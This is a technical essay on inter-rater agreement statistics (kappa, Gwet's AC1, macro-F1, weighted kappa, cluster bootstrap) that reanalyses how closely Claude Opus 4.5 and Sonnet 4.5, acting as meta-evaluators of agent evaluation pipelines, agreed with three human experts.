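Raw agreement is (78 + 2 + 2) / 100 = 0.82. Cohen's chance term is 0.87² + 0.08² + 0.05² = 0.766, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766), or about 0.23. Fleiss' kappa is the same because both raters have the same totals. AC1's chance term is (0.87 × 0.13 + 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 2 = 0.117, so AC1 is (0.82 − 0.117) / (1 − 0.117), or about 0.80.

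Suppose raw agreement stays at 0.82 but the three verdicts are equally common. The chance term is then 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for kappa and 1/2 × 3 × (1/3 × 2/3) = 1/3 for AC1, so both coefficients are 0.73.

| | Chance term, A dominant | Coefficient | Chance term, equal categories | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa | 0.766 | 0.23 | 0.333 | 0.73 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.117 | 0.80 | 0.333 | 0.73 |

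So the coefficients differ entirely because of the dominant category. As one verdict becomes more common, kappa's chance term rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's chance term cannot exceed 0.5, and with three categories the limit is 1/3. With *q* categories, the chance term is at least 1/*q* for Fleiss' kappa and at most 1/*q* for AC1, so AC1 can't be lower than Fleiss' kappa on the same data.

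Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa differ when the raters choose labels at different rates. Suppose that in all 18 disagreements rater 1 said A and rater 2 said something else. Rater 1 would then choose A 96 times and rater 2 only 78 times, which looks like a bias in at least one of them. Yet Cohen's kappa rises from 0.23 to 0.27, while Fleiss' kappa and AC1 do not change. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows that, in general, Cohen's kappa is lower at the same raw agreement when the raters' totals are similar than when they differ.

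Published results for LLM judges also show the effect of a dominant category. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge that labelled violations of a rubric agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same raw agreement, 84.9%, on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.51. From the kappa formula, chance agreement was about 54% for the rubric labels and 69% for MT-Bench.

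*Reliability without Validity* reports that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges it tested. It wrongly attributes the gap to balanced labels raising chance agreement. When raters use the labels at similar rates, balanced labels give the lowest possible chance agreement, 0.5 with two categories and 0.33 with three. Chance agreement of 0.69 requires one label to be much more common than the rest.

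### The dispute over AC1

Feinstein and Cicchetti described cases in 1990 where raters agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. Gwet gives an extreme example in which two raters decide whether each of 125 people has a certain trait. Both say yes 118 times, they disagree seven times, and they never both say no. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but chance agreement by Scott's method is 94.6%, so Scott's coefficient is −0.03. Gwet calls this negative value the opposite of what intuition would suggest. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, is 0.94 for the same ratings.

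That intuition is debatable, since every time one of these raters said no, the other said yes. A better argument for AC1 comes from Gwet's analysis, which keeps the raters the same and changes the items. Suppose two raters are each right 90% of the time, whichever of two answers is correct, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 82% of items. If each answer is correct for half the items, kappa is 0.64. If one answer is correct for 95% of the items, kappa falls to 0.25, although the raters are equally accurate in both cases.

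AC1 also changes in this example, rising from 0.64 to 0.76. A simpler coefficient that sets chance at 1/*q* stays at 0.64. Gwet calls it the G-index, and others call it PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). It only rescales raw agreement, so it can't distinguish raters who follow the evidence from raters who always give the most common answer. Gwet prefers AC1 because it comes closer to the "true" reliability, which is the share of items on which the raters agree once every agreement that involved a guess is removed from the set. All disagreements stay in the set, even those that involved a guess. For these two raters, the true value would be 0.78 if all their mistakes came from guessing.

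In a simulation where one category contained 95% of the items and raters guessed 5% of the time, kappa was 32% to 39% too low on average and AC1 was less than 1% too low. When one rater guessed 20% of the time, kappa was 56% to 60% too low and AC1 was 1% to 2% too low.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that this test was bound to favour AC1, because Gwet defined the true value with the same guessing model from which AC1 comes. Their main objection is to AC1's chance term, which for two categories is 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*). This is how often two independent raters with the same rating habits would *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which Vach and Gerke consider counterintuitive. As a result, at a given raw agreement, AC1 rises as one category becomes more dominant, even though chance agreement is then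 more likely.

AC1 can therefore be high even when the raters' verdicts are unrelated. Vach and Gerke give an even worse case, in which two raters each say yes to 90 of 100 items and never both say no. They agree on 80 items, the fewest possible with those totals. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. With three categories, two raters who ignored the pipelines and said A 87% of the time, tie 8% and B 5% would have an AC1 of about 0.73. The raters in the invented table, who used the three verdicts at the same rates but looked at the pipelines, had an AC1 of 0.80.

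Kappa measures association, meaning whether one rater's verdict helps to predict the other's. One argument for AC1 is that a user may simply want to know how often a second rater would give the same answer, but raw agreement already measures that and is easier to understand. Vach and Gerke don't rule out a separate role for AC1. They also think that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems, since any reasonable measure has to depend on how common each category is.

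When nearly every rating is A, the raters may have studied each case carefully and found A better, or they may have chosen A out of habit. Kappa can be close to zero and AC1 high either way, because the table contains too few cases in which B was better. For the 100 invented comparisons, Gwet's variance formulas give 95% intervals of about −0.02 to 0.48 for kappa and 0.70 to 0.89 for AC1. Kappa is this imprecise because it depends heavily on the four cases in which both raters chose something other than A. Adding cases where B is better would help more than changing the coefficient.

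AC1 can be high even when raters disagree widely about how common something is. In the catheter audit, AC1 was 0.79, while Fleiss' kappa was 0.20. Among the 117 patients, one physician judged 1 catheter inappropriate, another 10, and the third 30. The estimated rate of inappropriate catheters would therefore range from 0.9% to 25.6%, depending on the physician. Çetin and Danış nonetheless recommend reporting a coefficient such as AC1 alongside kappa, which is reasonable as long as readers see both.

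AC1 has still become more popular. Vach and Gerke found that citations of Gwet's 2008 paper rose from 3 in 2010 to 160 in 2021. They date much of the interest to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013). That paper, which Gwet co-authored, applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorders.

Researchers who test LLM judges have followed both traditions. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses AC1 as its main coefficient because its labels are so uneven, and includes Fleiss' kappa only for completeness. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) also favours AC1, since most of the search results it covers are irrelevant to the query. Where nearly all documents in a group had the same label, kappa fell towards zero while AC1 still varied. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury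 to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also cites uneven labels but chooses Cohen's kappa, on the grounds that it handles them better than F1, a measure from machine learning. The AC1 values in the first two papers therefore can't be compared with the kappa values in the third, even though all three papers were responding to the same problem.

Zhou and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa for agreement among their experts (0.923) and AC1 for agreement between the meta-evaluator model and the experts (0.687). Because these are different coefficients, the difference between them doesn't measure how far the model falls short of a human. The most useful thing a study can publish is the full table of verdicts, because readers can use it to calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

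### Spearman correlation and macro-F1

Raw agreement, AC1 and the kappas defined above ignore the order of the verdicts, in which a tie falls between A and B. They count A against B as one disagreement, the same as A against a tie. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) uses the order. To calculate it, one codes the verdicts as, say, 1 for A, 0 for a tie and −1 for B, converts the codes to ranks, and takes the ordinary correlation between the two raters' ranks. ρ is 1 if the ranks move together perfectly, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they move in perfectly opposite directions. For the invented table, ρ is about 0.22.

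But ρ measures correlation rather than agreement, so a high ρ can conceal a consistent lean towards one pipeline, which is a serious fault in a meta-evaluator. Suppose the experts call half the cases ties and choose B in the rest, while a model chooses A wherever the experts chose a tie, and a tie wherever they chose B. The model has ranked the cases exactly as the experts did, so ρ is 1 even though the two never give the same verdict.

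Zhou and colleagues describe both AC1 and Spearman's ρ as chance-corrected. This is wrong for ρ, which isn't calculated by taking the share of matching verdicts and subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The mistake is understandable because ρ is about zero when ratings are unrelated, although AC1 may not be.

Weighted kappa uses the order better because it still measures agreement. In the quadratic version, each disagreement is weighted by the square of the distance between the verdicts, so a disagreement between A and B counts four times as much as one between A and a tie. The quadratic version gives 0.27 on the invented table, slightly above the ordinary kappa. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses it for a judge that scores the structure of proposed laws on an ordered scale.

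Macro-F1 shows whether the raters agree on the rare verdicts as well as the common one. For each category, F1 is twice the number of items that both raters put in it, divided by the sum of the two raters' totals for that category. In the invented table, F1 is 156/174 (0.90) for A, 4/16 (0.25) for ties and 4/10 (0.40) for B. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.52, so the 5 cases of B count as much as the 87 cases of A.

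To see what this adds, replace rater 2 with a program that always answers A:

| | Rater 2 | Program that always answers A |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with rater 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

By raw agreement and AC1, the program is better than a rater who looks at the pipelines. Kappa and macro-F1 both expose it.

Macro-F1 isn't chance-corrected either. With three categories, two raters who label independently but choose each category as often as each other would score about 0.33, however common each category is, so 0.33 is a better baseline than 0. Macro-F1 is also unstable when a category has few cases. If rater 2 labels a case B, changing rater 1's label from A to B can raise the F1 for B from 0.40 to 0.55.

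### "Substantial" and other labels

Papers often translate a coefficient into words. Most use the scale of Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch recommended these bands as a guideline but acknowledged that they were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Reaching a cutoff such as 0.61 does not make agreement good enough for a particular purpose. Other statisticians set different cutoffs or used different labels, so a kappa of 0.80 can be called "substantial", "good" or "excellent".

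Applying the scale to AC1 is worse, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa on the same data. In the invented table, agreement is "fair" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should use the labels for AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice. In the catheter audit, Çetin and Danış compared the decisions of two of the physicians with those of a senior colleague. Each of the two made 1,170 yes-or-no decisions about possible reasons for a catheter. Agreement was "substantial" by kappa (0.63 and 0.71) and "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.89 and 0.93). Çetin and Danış caution that the labels weren't made for AC1, but they apply them to AC1 in their abstract.

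The labels also don't reflect sampling error. The 95% interval for kappa in the invented table runs from "poor" to "moderate". Gwet has proposed a stricter method that assigns a label only if one can be 95% confident that the true value lies in that band or a higher one. Under this method, the label for kappa in the invented table would drop from "fair" to "slight". *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* applies the method to a survey of stakeholders.

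A fixed threshold is more useful when it determines how a result is used. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which uses an LLM judge on simulated legal conversations, treats a PABAK of 0.70 or more as strong agreement. Between 0.60 and 0.69, a result needs support from another coefficient. Below 0.60, the paper discloses the result but doesn't rely on it for its main claims. These cut-offs are still conventions, and with three verdicts a PABAK of 0.70 requires only 80% raw agreement, which a judge that always answers A might well reach.

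Comparing a judge's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other is usually more informative than describing it with a label such as "substantial". In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.71, and pairs of annotators had a kappa of 0.76 with each other. Both values count as "substantial", so the label doesn't show the difference between them. The two kinds of agreement should be measured in the same way, however. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compares its judges with labels combined from five experts, but compares the experts with one another in pairs. For the judge that checks whether a submission relied on memorised knowledge, agreement with the combined labels is 0.77, and agreement between pairs of experts ranges from 0.62 to 0.88. Combining labels averages out some individual mistakes, so the judge has a slightly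 easier target than each expert had. The paper also reports the judges' agreement with each expert separately, 0.66 to 0.88, which is a fairer comparison.

### Several verdicts on one case

A confidence interval shows how much a coefficient might change with a different sample of items. The usual formulas assume that the items are independent. This is often false in meta-evaluation, where one case produces several verdicts. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, each of the 40 cases is judged on five dimensions, giving 200 verdicts. If the model misunderstands what an agent is for, it may get both metric relevance and requirement fulfilment wrong. The 200 verdicts then contain less information than 200 verdicts on unrelated cases would.

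A standard approximation for the loss divides the number of verdicts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ_c*. Here *m* is the number of verdicts per case, and *ρ_c* is the correlation between successes on the same case (a different quantity from Spearman's ρ). With 82% raw agreement on 200 verdicts, five per case, the results are:

| Correlation within a case | Equivalent independent verdicts | 95% margin of error |
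|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±5 points |
| 0.3 | 91 | ±8 points |
| 1 | 40 | ±12 points |

A cluster bootstrap can estimate the interval without knowing the correlation in advance. It draws whole cases at random with replacement, keeps all the verdicts on each case together, and recalculates the coefficient. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Çetin and Danış resampled by patient, because each patient had ten checklist decisions, and repeated this 2,000 times. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* resampled its 135 submissions in the same way for its validity scores.

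The 40 cases in AgentEvalBench come from 20 agents, with two requirements per agent. A meta-evaluator that misreads an agent's code may do so in both cases, so the cautious choice is to resample agents rather than cases and accept a wider confidence interval.

Even then, the interval describes what would happen with other agents but the same experts. Gwet states that the variance formulas in the 2008 paper treat the raters as fixed and leave out any variation from choosing different ones. With three experts, that variation is hard to estimate and may be large. In the catheter audit, everyone used the same records and checklist, yet their counts of inappropriate catheters ranged from 1 to 30.

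## How far the meta-evaluator agreed with experts

Zhou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with three human experts, and the model picked the same overall winner as the experts in 39 of 40 cases. On individual dimensions, it agreed with them in 150 of 200 verdicts. A rater who always answered "EvalAgent" would have matched the experts in about 159. The model did much better than that rater on two of the five dimensions and worse on the other three.

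### The human study

Zhou and colleagues recruited three experts who had built agents, had at least three years' experience in machine learning or AI engineering, and had not worked on EvalAgent. Each expert judged the same 40 pairs of evaluations, one pair for each combination of 20 agents and two requirements. Every pair had one evaluation from EvalAgent and one from B4, the coding assistant that plans without EvalAgent's skills, so the study provides no evidence on how well the model judges the other three baselines.

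The experts had two hours of training, with five practice annotations and a calibration round, and then worked independently. They were allowed 15 to 20 minutes to study the agent and 20 to 30 minutes for each evaluation, and were instructed to read the plan before the code. Using the rubrics, they chose A, B or a tie on each dimension, gave a short reason, and calculated the overall winner from the weights. Each case took an average of 68 minutes, so each expert spent about 45 hours, and the three spent 136 hours in total.

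The experts saw the evaluations in random order and weren't told which system had produced each one, but they could still see each system's style. Under the generic requirement, EvalAgent's code came in two files for 19 of the 20 agents, and the length of its plans had a standard deviation of only nine lines. B4 typically wrote several times as much. After a few cases, an expert could probably tell that the evaluations came from the same two systems, and a general preference for EvalAgent's compact style could carry over from case to case.

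The experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons and B4 in 10%, and called the remaining 10.5% ties. The paper's abstract calls the 79.5% "human expert preference over baseline approaches", which readers could easily misread as the share of cases EvalAgent won. There were 40 cases, and 79.5% of 40 is 31.8, which isn't a whole number. The figure does fit the dimension-level verdicts, as either 159 of the 200 majority labels or 477 of the 600 individual ratings. Which of the two it is hardly matters, because the experts rarely disagreed.

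The three experts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.923, and any two of them agreed on 97.3% of items on average, which corresponds to eight two-to-one splits among the 200 items. For comparison, pairs of experts who judged coding agents for *Agent-as-a-Judge* disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements, even though those were yes-or-no questions. The three experts' training and detailed rubrics may explain their higher agreement, or the two pipelines may have differed greatly in quality.

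Zhou and colleagues also report that the experts disagreed about the overall winner in 8 of the 40 cases, which is hard to reconcile with only eight splits on individual dimensions. If the experts applied the weights correctly, each split would have to fall in a different case and change the winner there, but seven were on dimensions that carry only 15% of the weight. The 8 cases are more likely those in which the experts differed on any dimension.

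### A rater that always answers "EvalAgent"

Zhou and colleagues compared two models, Opus 4.5 and the smaller Sonnet 4.5, with the experts' majority vote. The table also shows how well the experts agreed with one another and how a rater that always answers "EvalAgent" would score. The paper doesn't report that rater's scores, the experts' AC1 or the models' Fleiss' kappa, but all of them can be calculated from its published figures.

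| | Raw agreement | Gwet's AC1 | Fleiss' kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 97.3% | 0.97 | 0.92 | – |
| Opus 4.5 with the majority label | 75.0% | 0.687 | 0.38 | 0.550 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with the majority label | 75.5% | 0.696 | 0.37 | 0.561 |
| Always "EvalAgent" with the majority label | 79.5% | 0.77 | −0.08 | 0.30 |

The published 95% intervals for Opus are 69.5% to 81.5% for raw agreement, 0.607 to 0.771 for AC1 and 0.476 to 0.623 for macro-F1. Sonnet's interval for raw agreement is the same, and its others are close, at 0.615 to 0.774 for AC1 and 0.477 to 0.639 for macro-F1. The intervals for raw agreement are about as wide as they would be for 200 independent verdicts. But each case supplies five verdicts, which may not be independent of each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

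Giving the same answer for every case beats both models on raw agreement and AC1. Its raw agreement of 79.5% lies inside both models' intervals, so the data don't show that either the constant answer or the models are better on these measures. Still, an AC1 of 0.687 is much less impressive given that the constant answer reaches 0.77. Both models do better than the constant answer on kappa and macro-F1, so they evidently pick up something about the cases.

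The kappa values also allow a fair comparison between the models and the experts, unlike the coefficients the paper chose. Raw agreement and AC1 are enough to calculate Fleiss' kappa because, with three possible verdicts, AC1's chance term is half of 1 minus Fleiss' chance term. For Opus, the published raw agreement of 0.75 and AC1 of 0.687 imply a chance term of 0.201 for AC1 and 0.597 for Fleiss' kappa, which gives a kappa of 0.38. The experts' kappa was 0.92, more than twice as high.

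This comparison still slightly favours the models, because they are compared with a majority label while each expert is compared with another individual. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) corrects for this by leaving out one human rater at a time and comparing that rater with the median of the rest. The correction would change little here. On average, an expert matched the majority label, which includes the expert's own vote, on 98.7% of items and matched another expert on 97.3%, both far above 75%.

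Cohen's kappa is 0 for the constant answer by definition. For Opus, calculating it requires knowing how often the model gave each verdict, which the paper doesn't report for the human study. The main results offer a stand-in. With Sonnet 4.5 writing the evaluations, Opus gave EvalAgent 134 wins, 43 ties and 23 losses against B4 across the five dimensions. Combined with the experts' 159, 21 and 20, these totals imply

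$$p_e = 0.795 \times 0.670 + 0.105 \times 0.215 + 0.100 \times 0.115 \approx 0.567$$

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.750 - 0.567}{1 - 0.567} \approx 0.42$$

This estimate is only a rough guide, because the verdicts in the main results are evidently not the ones in the human study. The paper doesn't state whether Sonnet 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5 wrote the evaluations that the experts saw, or which run of the meta-evaluator produced the verdicts. On plan quality, the experts' majority chose EvalAgent in 33 or 34 of 40 cases. In the main results, Opus chose it in 32 cases with Sonnet 4.5 as the writer and in 29 with Haiku 4.5. With those totals, Opus and the experts would have to agree in at least 25 cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 22 for Haiku 4.5, but the study reports only 20 matches.

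So either the experts judged different evaluations from those in the main results, or the model's verdicts came from a different run. This doesn't affect the Fleiss' kappa of 0.38, which uses only figures from the study itself. Cohen's kappa can't be lower than Fleiss' on the same data and is usually close to it when the raters' totals are similar, so about 0.4 is a reasonable summary of the agreement.

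### Agreement on each dimension

The average of 75% conceals very different results:

| Dimension | Experts' agreement in pairs | Experts' Fleiss' kappa | Opus 4.5 matches majority | Sonnet 4.5 matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement fulfilment | 96.7% | 0.937 | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Metric relevance | 100.0% | 1.000 | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| Code quality | 98.3% | 0.948 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Plan quality | 96.7% | 0.885 | 50.0% | 75.0% |
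| Plan-code alignment | 95.0% | 0.700 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Whether a match of 72.5% is good depends on how often the experts chose EvalAgent on that dimension. Zhou and colleagues don't publish those counts, but for three dimensions the experts' own agreement figures nearly determine them. On plan-code alignment, agreement of 95% with a kappa of 0.70 implies chance agreement of 0.833, which requires about 91% of the ratings to give the same verdict. That verdict must have been "EvalAgent", since the total of 159 EvalAgent verdicts would otherwise be impossible. The same calculation works for code quality and plan quality. It fails for metric relevance, because perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 whatever the chance agreement is. However, the total leaves about 57 EvalAgent verdicts for metric relevance and requirement fulfilment together.

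| Matches with the experts' majority | Always "EvalAgent" | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement fulfilment and metric relevance (80 verdicts) | about 57 | 77 | 68 |
| Code quality (40) | 32 | 29 | 29 |
| Plan quality (40) | 33 or 34 | 20 | 30 |
| Plan-code alignment (40) | about 36 | 24 | 24 |
| All dimensions (200) | 159 | 150 | 151 |

Opus agreed closely with the experts on requirement fulfilment and metric relevance, differing on only three of 80 verdicts. The experts chose B4 or a tie in about 23 of the 80, so Opus must have matched at least 20 or so of those, whereas always choosing EvalAgent would match none. The result for metric relevance is especially useful because this dimension has the most weight and depends heavily on judgment. A developer comparing the relevance of two sets of metrics has some reason to trust Opus, at least when one set resembles EvalAgent's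 and the other resembles B4's.

On code quality and the two plan dimensions, both models do worse than the constant answer. They reject EvalAgent in many cases where the experts preferred it. Opus's low macro-F1 also suggests that it identified only a few of the 18 or so cases where the experts didn't prefer EvalAgent. A developer can therefore infer very little from Opus's verdicts on these dimensions about what trained experts would have decided.

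### Are the plan dimensions subjective?

The experts rarely disagreed with one another on plan quality or plan-code alignment, the two criteria on which Opus's match with them was low. Any two experts agreed on 96.7% of plan quality verdicts and 95% of plan-code alignment verdicts. They also agreed on 96.7% of requirement fulfilment verdicts, and there Opus matched them 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low match to the "inherent subjectivity" of the two criteria, but the experts' agreement suggests that this isn't the whole reason.

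Zhou and colleagues cite the experts' lower kappa on plan-code alignment, 0.700, as support for their explanation. But that value is low mostly because kappa drops when most items receive the same verdict, even if raters rarely disagree. The experts disagreed on about three of the 40 items, only one more than on requirement fulfilment, where kappa was 0.937. Measured by AC1, their agreement on plan-code alignment would be about 0.95.

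The explanation also doesn't fit where the disagreements occurred. Opus matched the experts on 97.5% of verdicts about metric relevance, which is a matter of opinion, but on only 60% of verdicts about plan-code alignment, which a reviewer can largely check. Sonnet matched the experts on 75% of plan quality verdicts and Opus on 50%. Both models judged the same 40 pairs, so a property of the plans can't by itself account for the gap.

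Subjectivity may explain the disagreement, since it lowers agreement elsewhere. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five LLM judges and three people rated the same items on several rubrics. Agreement between judges and humans was 88% of the level between humans on a verifiable rubric, but only 58% and 66% on two subjective ones.

A more likely explanation for the plan dimensions is that the experts and the models applied different standards, each fairly consistently. They may have treated ties differently, for example. The experts called 21 of the 200 items a tie. In the main results against B4, Opus called 43 ties with Sonnet 4.5 as the writer and 42 with Haiku 4.5. On plan-code alignment alone, it called 15 and 13, while the experts chose something other than EvalAgent only about four times. The experts' instructions reserved ties for approaches that were "genuinely equivalent",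 but the rubric for plan-code alignment allows a difference of one feature. A model that applied the rubric literally would call ties where an expert saw a small but real difference.

Ties can't explain Sonnet's disagreements with the experts, though. When Sonnet 4.5 was both the writer and the judge, it called only five ties on plan-code alignment but gave B4 15 wins. The experts' verdicts show no similar pattern. Sonnet may have favored B4 for implementing more planned features, but the published totals aren't enough to tell.

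*RealMath-Eval* (2026) found similar mismatches in another field when it examined students' mathematics solutions that language models and experts had scored differently. The experts consistently required the milestones in the rubric, while the models were lenient if a solution had a plausible direction or a correct final answer. In two cases, the model identified the student's main error but still gave too high a score. The paper concludes that the models had more trouble deciding how many points to deduct for errors than detecting them.

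Language models judging research plans were instead stricter than experts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three models with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. The models agreed 89% to 98% of the time when the experts said that a plan violated a rubric item, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts said that it satisfied the item. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the experts' majority on which plan was better overall in 50% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08. A majority vote of the three models matched it in 69% of cases, with a kappa of 0.30. The study used scientific plans and older models, but its results suggest that language models have difficulty judging plans as experts do.

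The dimensions could still be subjective in one sense, even though the three experts hardly ever disagreed. The experts trained together and went through a calibration round, so some of their agreement may reflect conventions they settled on there. Three other experts with a different trainer might agree with one another just as closely and reach different verdicts. The models received written rubrics but, as far as the paper describes, no practice cases with feedback.

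*Trace2Eval* provides some evidence for this reading. The researchers refined the scoring instructions until human annotators agreed closely, then gave the same instructions to a language-model judge. The judge's scores didn't align well enough with the human ones, so instructions that were sufficient for trained people were evidently not sufficient for the model. The researchers kept the human scores fixed and rewrote the judge's instructions over several rounds, specifying what evidence it needed and where the boundary between two scores lay. The judge then reached human-level agreement on several dimensions.

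The same approach might well repair the two plan dimensions, but it requires human verdicts to correct against. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method that needs no human labels. It uses disagreements among several judges to find the unclear clauses of a rubric, then clarifies them. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with humans than before. So a team can't fix the meta-evaluator's plan rubrics just by rewording them until Opus and Sonnet give the same answer.

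### Why the overall winner still matched

Opus disagreed with the experts on 50 of the 200 dimension verdicts but on only one overall winner. The weighting of the dimensions explains most of this difference. Of the 50 disagreements, 36 were on plan quality and plan-code alignment, which carry too little weight to change the winner when one pipeline wins on both metric relevance and code quality.

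Suppose the experts pick EvalAgent on all five dimensions, while Opus picks EvalAgent on metrics and code, rates requirement fulfilment a tie, and picks B4 on both plan dimensions. EvalAgent still wins, and the case counts as a match even though Opus matched the experts on only two of the five dimensions.

The disagreements on code quality are harder to dismiss, because Opus disagreed with the experts on 11 of 40 verdicts and the dimension has a weight of 25%. But a wrong verdict on code quality changes the overall winner only if the other dimensions are close. If EvalAgent wins metric relevance, requirement fulfilment and either plan dimension, it scores 0.60 and wins even if it loses on code quality. Changing a code quality win to a tie lowers its score by only 0.125. Some of the wrong verdicts may also have favoured EvalAgent in cases it was winning anyway.

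Agreement on the overall winner was also easier to reach because EvalAgent probably won most of the cases. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the 40 cases the experts decided in its favor. In the main results, Opus preferred EvalAgent to B4 in 36 cases with Sonnet 4.5 as the writer and 35 with Haiku 4.5. If Opus chose EvalAgent about as often in the human study, where it matched the experts on all but one case, the experts chose EvalAgent in 34 to 37 cases. Always answering "EvalAgent" would then match the experts' overall winner 85% to 92.5% of the time.

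Opus's 97.5%, or 39 of 40, beats the constant answer by between two and five cases. Sonnet's 90.0%, or 36 of 40, is about what the constant answer would achieve. The sample is too small to conclude much more. The exact 95% interval runs from about 87% to almost 100% for Opus and from 76% to 97% for Sonnet, and both intervals treat the two cases for each agent as independent.

The overall match is still relevant to a team choosing between two ways of generating evaluations, because the team needs to know the overall winner. The result suggests that Opus can recognise a large difference in quality between two pipelines much as trained experts do. A team whose two candidates are close would need to know how well the model judges close cases, and this study contains few of them. A developer who wants to improve a particular pipeline needs accurate verdicts on each dimension, because a criticism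 such as "your plan doesn't match your code" is useful only if it is true.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of the human study with a newer meta-evaluator by early December 2026. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are well behind the current models. A stronger model might do better, especially on plan-code alignment, which depends on careful reading. It is less clear that greater ability would help where the model and the experts use different standards.

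The closest recent result is for a smaller task, scoring individual turns from agent runs. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and three experts with backgrounds in software engineering, data analysis and compliance auditing scored the same 50 turns on four dimensions. Across the 200 scores, Cohen's kappa was 0.851 between the model and the experts' average, and 0.874 among the experts. Agreement was highest on whether a turn served the agent's goal, for which the scoring guide had the most concrete descriptions. It was lower on whether the agent had checked its results sufficiently, which is more open to interpretation.

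*ClawTrack* concludes that the model performs about as well as an individual annotator, which is slightly generous because the experts' average is easier to match than a single expert. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the same kind of mismatch made judges seem to surpass the human level on one rubric, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers used matching references. Still, a kappa of 0.85 is far above the roughly 0.4 that Opus 4.5 reached on whole pipelines. The newer model may explain part of the difference, but scoring one turn against a concrete description is also much easier than comparing two folders of plans and code.

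*EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests generated evaluations without expert verdicts. It has a language model build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark, then checks whether the two rank AI models in the same order. The paper uses this design partly because judging a generated benchmark's quality directly takes so much human expertise. The original benchmark provides a reference that Zhou and colleagues didn't have, but the method only works for tasks that already have a good benchmark.

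## Repeatability, bias and the choice of rubric

Besides the comparison with experts, Zhou and colleagues ran two checks that needed no human judges. They compared Opus 4.5's verdicts with Sonnet 4.5's, and they ran Opus three times on the same cases. Both checks measure reliability (whether repeated judgments agree) but not validity (whether the judgments are right). If both models always chose the shorter pipeline, for example, they would pass both checks.

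### Agreement between Opus and Sonnet

The two models gave the same verdict in 86.6% of comparisons, pooled over all four baselines. But EvalAgent won most of these comparisons, so two unconnected judges would also have agreed most of the time. EvalAgent's win rate, with a tie counted as half a win, was 91.6% under Opus and 87.1% under Sonnet. Overall ties were rare, so chance agreement is about

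$$0.916 \times 0.871 + 0.084 \times 0.129 \approx 0.809$$

and the chance-corrected coefficient is (0.866 − 0.809) / (1 − 0.809), or 0.30. The last two columns below repeat this calculation for each baseline.

| EvalAgent against | Win rate, Opus | Win rate, Sonnet | Agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (single prompt) | 93.1% | 91.9% | 89.4% | 86.1% | 0.24 |
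| B2 (source code only) | 96.9% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.00 |
| B3 (traces, no plan) | 88.8% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 73.3% | 0.30 |
| B4 (traces and plan) | 87.5% | 86.9% | 88.8% | 77.7% | 0.50 |

B2 won so rarely that there were hardly any cases in which the models could have agreed on anything except EvalAgent, so the zero for B2 doesn't prove that they judged those cases at random. The result for B4, the most informative baseline, is more encouraging.

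With either Opus or Sonnet as the judge, B1 and B2 were easier for EvalAgent to beat than B3 and B4. But the order within each pair reverses between the two judges, and EvalAgent's closest rival was B4 with Opus and B3 with Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues' statement that both models rank the baselines in the same order is therefore only roughly true.

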